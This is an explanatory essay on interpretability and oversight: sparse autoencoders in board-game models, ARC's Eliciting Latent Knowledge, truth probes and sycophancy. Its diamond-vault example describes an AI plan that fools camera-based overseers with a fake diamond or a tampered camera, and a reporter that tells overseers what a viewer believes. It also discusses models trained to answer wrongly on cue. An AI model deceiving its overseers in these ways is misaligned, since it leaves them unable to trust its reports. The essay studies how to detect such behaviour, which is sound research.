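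In most language models, nobody knows which features a sparse autoencoder should find. Board games avoid this problem because researchers can list facts about the board in advance. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders for each of two transformers, the Othello-GPT model trained on random games and a similar model trained on 16 million human chess games.

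They scored each autoencoder in two ways. Coverage measures how well single features detect single facts, such as a knight on F3. For each fact, it takes the feature that detects it best and calculates

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the feature's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it detects. Coverage is the average of these scores. The second score, reconstruction, measures how well all the features together recover the board. It uses any feature that was right at least 95% of the time about some fact in 1,000 labelled games, and tests these features on another 1,000.

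| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The features depend on what the network has learned, since features from a network with random weights contain almost no information about the board. Together, the features of the trained networks recover most of the board, but they rarely correspond to single squares. Suppose that a feature responds to a common arrangement of pieces that includes a knight on F3. Whenever the feature is active, there is a knight on F3, but if it detects only a third of such knights, its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.33 / 1.33 = 0.5. Three such features could together detect every knight on F3, even though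 no single feature corresponds to it.

This could also help explain why, as Paulo and Belrose found, autoencoders with different random starting points learn different features. There are many ways to divide the positions with a knight on F3 into groups, and two autoencoders could learn different groupings while preserving the same information. An overseer monitoring a concept would then need to find all the features that represent it, and find them again after each new training run.

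Searching without labels has one clear advantage here, because the autoencoder features usually represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move, an idea that researchers using linear probes had to think of themselves. Some chess features were also surprisingly general, such as one that responded whenever a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. Many others only detected particular characters in the list of moves.

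Karvonen and colleagues still needed the labelled games to work out what each feature indicated, and linear probes trained with labels recovered the board better than the features did. Standard measures of autoencoder quality were also unreliable. Doubling the number of features improved both board scores but didn't change those measures. Researchers might have missed that improvement in a language model, where there is no board to check.

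Karvonen and colleagues didn't test whether more human-like networks have more recognisable features. Researchers could test this by taking several networks that perform a task equally well but resemble people to different degrees, training the same kind of autoencoder on each, and comparing how well each one's features cover the concepts people use. Sucholutsky and Griffiths' experiment with few labels is a similar test for probes, but it covers only images.

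Both board scores also depend on a list of facts that the researchers wrote. If a network tracks a useful property of the board that no chess player has ever named, a feature for that property adds nothing to either score.

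## When would a shared map still leave a model's knowledge hidden?

Even if a model organises the world just as people do, and researchers have labelled every part of its map, they could still misread what the model takes to be true. A good model of the world includes people's beliefs, some of which are wrong. For example, to predict both a thief who has swapped a painting for a copy and a museum curator who hasn't noticed, a model has to represent two answers to where the original is.

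Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC describes the problem as closely related to ontology identification.

### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and many devices controlled by an AI. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the start of the camera's video and a planned series of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out the plan with the best one. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera, can therefore get a perfect rating.

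The predictor must account for the swap somewhere in its computation to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope it stays accurate when they can't follow the plan.

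Two different reporters could pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor represents what is at each point in the room, the translator checks those points for a diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
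|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| Clumsy theft | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Swap for a perfect fake | Diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

The training data contain only cases like the first two. Even a few undetected swaps would make training favour the simulator, because people would label them "still there". If people label 10,000 videos and miss 50 swaps, for example, the translator gets 50 answers marked wrong and the simulator gets none.

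Better labels help only up to a point. The person who planned the tampering knows what they did and could supply the labels. Those labels would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would go wrong only on tricks that no person understands, which matter most. AI assistants could teach people about more tricks, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a network may learn from data much faster than anyone can turn its knowledge into explanations.

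### Two points on one map

A human-like map doesn't determine which reporter training will produce. The diamond's actual location and the location where a guard believes it is are both points on the same map of the building. Researchers could therefore decode the map's coordinates perfectly and still read off the location the guard believes instead of the actual one.

Language models do seem to represent both. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested two models with 7 billion parameters on stories in which a character has a false belief, for example because someone moved an object while its owner was away. Linear probes could decode what the character believed and, separately, what an all-knowing observer would believe. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), steering activations along these directions changed the models' performance, even on tasks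 not used to fit the probes. Later work found more reliable representations of belief in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

This helps in one way, since a probe can only pick out the truth if the model represents it separately from the character's belief. But it also means that the predictor may have already computed human beliefs, so a human simulator wouldn't have to compute them from scratch.

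It is less clear that models hold a detailed picture of the particular person they are talking to. Published probes identified a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model's activations with 94–98% accuracy. But Garg found that a classifier using only the conversation's text scored 92–98%. The conversations were role-play written to reveal these attributes, so the results can't show whether models hold such a picture.

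### Is honest translation the simpler solution?

The best argument for optimism is that training tends to find simple solutions, and translation looks simpler than simulation. A simulator needs a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while a translator only needs to locate each human concept in the predictor. If the predictor's concepts are close to ours, a short description is enough to locate each one.

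If the only options were a translator and a model of human reasoning, training that prefers shorter programs would produce the translator whenever the translation was shorter than the model. Christiano and colleagues object that the translation has no obvious maximum length. As a predictor grows, it may describe a room in terms of molecules, atoms or fields, and the translation back to "diamond" gets longer each time, while the model of human reasoning stays the same length.

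A shared map answers that objection because it keeps t small. But it doesn't solve the problem when the predictor already represents what people believe. The reporter can then point to that representation with complexity p, which is much smaller than h, so the condition becomes t < p. In a model trained on human writing, "the diamond is in the room" and "a viewer would think that the diamond is in the room" might each correspond to a single direction. Simplicity would then hardly favour either, and a few mislabelled videos could decide which one the reporter learns to report.

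Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising computation during training. This might favour a translator, which can reuse the predictor's results, over a simulator, which has to work through a person's reasoning. They considered this relatively promising, but it fails if the human reasoning in the training cases is easy to imitate.

Another idea is to penalise reporters that rely on the finished video, since a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. A counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then work out that people will see nothing wrong before it works out whether he steals anything. A reporter that answers as early as possible would use that result and say that the diamond is safe.

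These worst-case arguments show that a method could fail, not that it usually would, and networks often generalise as their designers intend. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether matching the two ontologies made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Their distinction is still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, with the quality stated each time, and then asking it to answer as if the oversight were ideal. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly from the evaluators used in training to an ideal one that doesn't exist.

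### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a small version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so he accepts 37 + 15 = 62.

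The researchers fitted linear probes only to Alice's prompts. The model answers these correctly, so a probe could have learned to predict either the correct answer or the model's answer. They then applied the probes to Bob's prompts, which the model answers incorrectly. In the middle layers, the probes still mostly gave the correct answer. In later layers, their behaviour was less predictable.

Mallen and colleagues scored a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Like Garg, they reported how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling the probe recovered. The floor was the score of a probe trained on Bob's own labels, and the ceiling was the score of one trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, where probes were fitted on Alice's easy questions and tested on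 Bob's hard ones, the best method recovered 75%. With an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87, that is a score of about 0.79.

In the addition task, a model more or less needs the correct sum to work out Bob's, so it isn't surprising that a probe can find it. In a more informative task, the question was whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob answered by looking for words such as "not" and "never". The models could have ignored the real relation between the sentences when answering as Bob, but the same type of probe still recovered 86% of the gap.

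Methods that don't use labels did much worse. One of them searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. It recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used everyone's. A likely reason, given in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), is that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be the model's knowledge. It could instead be a fictional character's opinions, which can be just as consistent as the truth.

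The experiment is encouraging, but its problem is easier than the vault in several ways. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and most of the fine-tuning changed them only slightly, which probably left their existing representation of the truth intact. Alice's labels were also always correct. Bob's mistakes followed simple rules, whereas an evaluator's depend on everything the evaluator sees and believes. Even so, the result shows that a probe trained where the truth and the model's output agree does not always follow the output.

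### Truth or accepted belief?

Truth probes also transfer between unrelated subjects. Garg reanalysed published probes that researchers had fitted to number comparisons and then tested on Spanish-to-English translations. The probes classified 97% of the translations correctly, while a classifier trained only on the wording of the number comparisons got 49%, no better than guessing. Wording alone was enough to classify 97–99% of the number comparisons correctly, so only the transfer result is evidence that the probes detect more than wording.

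The transfer shows that the probes detect more than wording, but they could still be detecting what informed people accept rather than truth, because anyone who speaks both languages would give the same labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such probes capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that the probes may track the model's own belief, which can be wrong, and finds that this signal helps to predict when a model will take back an answer. An overseer of the vault would want to find the model's own belief.

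Some known failures have little to do with human belief. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of a 32-layer model. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements, but up to layer 10 they got almost every negated version wrong. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. The probes also failed to transfer to statements that required intermediate results, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany.

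Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a failure closer to the human simulator. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and ethics, but scored only about 0.55, near chance, on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A probe fitted to all the data together did well on each kind, so the model did contain a direction that covered them all, but finding it took labelled examples of sycophancy.

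Chat training seems to have made sycophantic lies harder to detect with probes fitted to other kinds of truth. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, these probes scored 0.74 on such lies before chat training and 0.62 afterwards. Ying and colleagues also found that steering the model along the most general truth direction slightly reduced its confidence in correct answers, while steering along more specific directions increased it. The direction most convenient for an overseer to read may therefore not be one the model uses.

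Role-play separates truth from belief more directly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the probes had to distinguish true from false answers given under the same character's instructions.

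To find out what the probes were tracking, the researchers separated truth from three things that usually accompany it. In the first test, the false answer followed an instruction and the true one broke it. For example, the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and shown "[11]" and "(13)". In the second, false answers were more probable than true ones. In the third, the model played someone who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but might or might not express it. Every existing probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, whose training data included correct answers that broke instructions, passed all three. This suggests that the model already contained the information and that the earlier probes' training data was too narrow to isolate it.

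*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared two kinds of false claim: those a historical figure's contemporaries believed, such as that an ether carries light, and those they would have rejected. When a model played the figure, the probe's truth scores fell less for the claims the period believed, so the role affected the scores. But the scores stayed well short of full belief. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a character's answers raised the score for the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43.

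Those two figures imply that, before the fine-tuning, false claims that many people once believed already scored about 0.38, more than a third of the way from false to true. The score may be that high because these claims are more plausible than the false statements that set the zero point, but we would also expect it if the probe partly measures whether people accept a claim.

Together, the 2026 results suggest that researchers can usually read the truth from a model if they have labelled examples in which it differs from whatever might be confused with it. They can make such examples for arithmetic and the shape of the Earth, but nobody can make them for the perfect fake in the vault.

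### Concepts that people lack

The question about the diamond can at least be stated in human terms. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to such questions because an overseer doesn't need to understand every detail of a plan. If the AI defeats the camera through a transistor quirk unknown to physicists, the reporter only needs to indicate that the diamond is gone. This limit helps less when overseers want to know why a plan is good or what it will lead to in ten years.

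Chess provides the best evidence about both the concepts that networks share with people and those they don't. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) fitted probes for concepts that human players use, such as material advantage and king safety, at many layers and stages of training. Many of these concepts became readable as the network learned. This is better evidence for natural abstractions than agreement between language models, since AlphaZero never saw human writing. But AlphaZero and human players share a board, rules and a goal, and people and AI systems share much less outside chess.

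Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that players don't have. They compared AlphaZero's activations along the line of play it preferred with those along lines it rejected, and searched for a vector v such that

v · (activations on the preferred line) > v · (activations on the rejected line)

across many positions. They kept a vector only if examples of it helped a weaker version of the network to choose better moves in related positions, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. With so few players, some of the gain could be practice, but the study at least makes it plausible that people can learn a machine's concept from examples, without having a word for it.

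The method depends on having an outside standard, which in chess is winning. A concept that helps a student win is worth learning, even if no one can explain it. If an AI had an unfamiliar concept of a fair society, there would be no comparable test, and its students might be learning its mistakes. The approach is also slow, and even in a domain as small as chess, it took some of the best players in the world to learn a handful of concepts.

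### Good outputs from disorderly networks

This all assumes that a model has a reasonably tidy map to read. Kumar and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which compares small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull, by turning each point's coordinates into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others learned to copy the finished picture through ordinary training.

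The two networks produced nearly identical images of a skull, but their internal structure differed. In the evolved network, changing one connection could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the network trained to copy the image, similar changes distorted the picture haphazardly. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured, entangled representation, and suggest that large models may have it too.

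If they are right, human-like answers are poor evidence of a human-like map. A probe might find "harm" in every case used to fit it but miss a new case that the network handles with a separate fragment. Some of the networks described earlier look fractured. Othello-GPT works out much of its board from hundreds of local rules, and Park's city network couldn't use distances to new cities to answer other kinds of question.

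However, there are good reasons to doubt that the result extends to large models. Encoding the fact that faces are symmetrical doesn't help a network that has to reproduce only one picture, but it would help one that has to draw millions of faces. Picbreeder's visitors also kept choosing pictures that varied in interesting ways, which could favour tidy networks. Examining single connections may also miss the order in a network, because that order can lie along directions that combine many neurons. When Qin and colleagues moved a family role from one name to another, Gemma's answers changed coherently, which is hard to explain if the model is thoroughly disordered.

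### Why space is a favourable case

Most of the evidence for maps in networks concerns space, which is an unusually easy case, partly because it has few dimensions. If a model's map matches a human one except for a shift and a linear transformation, lining up the two takes d + 1 known points, where d is the number of dimensions. Three cities are enough for a flat map. The 66 dimensions that Du and colleagues derived for everyday objects would require at least 67 objects, and more if the measurements are noisy. We don't know how many dimensions a concept like cruelty has, so we don't know how many examples it would require.

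Researchers can also use an atlas to check where a probe places Lyon. For values, they have only human judgements as labels, and people disagree about them. If a probe's results differ from those judgements, the probe might be faulty, or the model might be taking more into account than the people did.

The third advantage is redundancy. Countless texts contain clues to where Lyon is, and their errors mostly cancel out. If n texts each have an independent error of typical size s, and all share a bias b, the typical error of their average is

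√(b² + s²/n)

If 1,000 texts have individual errors of 100 kilometres and no shared bias, their average is off by about 3 kilometres. A shared bias of 50 kilometres would leave the average off by about 50, however many texts there are. Travellers and surveyors would soon notice such a bias on a map of France, but shared moral errors can last much longer. Into the 1980s, many doctors thought that newborn babies hardly felt pain. If a model had been trained only on their writing, the same mistake would have recurred throughout its training data.

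Human writing is therefore highly redundant about values too, but what it repeats is people's opinions. That is ideal material for a human simulator.

Yudkowsky thinks human concepts mostly won't translate into a strong AI's ontology. Wentworth disagrees, but in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* he gives that view about a 10–20% chance of being basically right. If it is, he writes, a 99% chance of doom seems reasonable, because instructions, values and attempts to read the system's thoughts would all depend on translations that fail under pressure.

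Yudkowsky's reply places concepts on a gradient. Predictive concepts, such as electrons, are at one end, and concepts that depend on the mind using them, which he calls reflective, are at the other. Concepts about possible actions fall in between. "Easy to understand" is a reflective concept. People have it because thinking takes them effort, whereas an AI might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

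Yudkowsky also worries that, even with a short translation, current training methods may not reliably make an AI pursue the concept its builders chose. He guesses that this accounts for more of his disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth doubts that they differ much on this, because he doesn't rely on such training either. One of his hopes is to find the part of a network that searches for plans and aim it directly at a chosen concept. In the vault example, anyone doing this would first have to be sure that the concept was the diamond's safety and not a viewer's belief that the diamond is safe.
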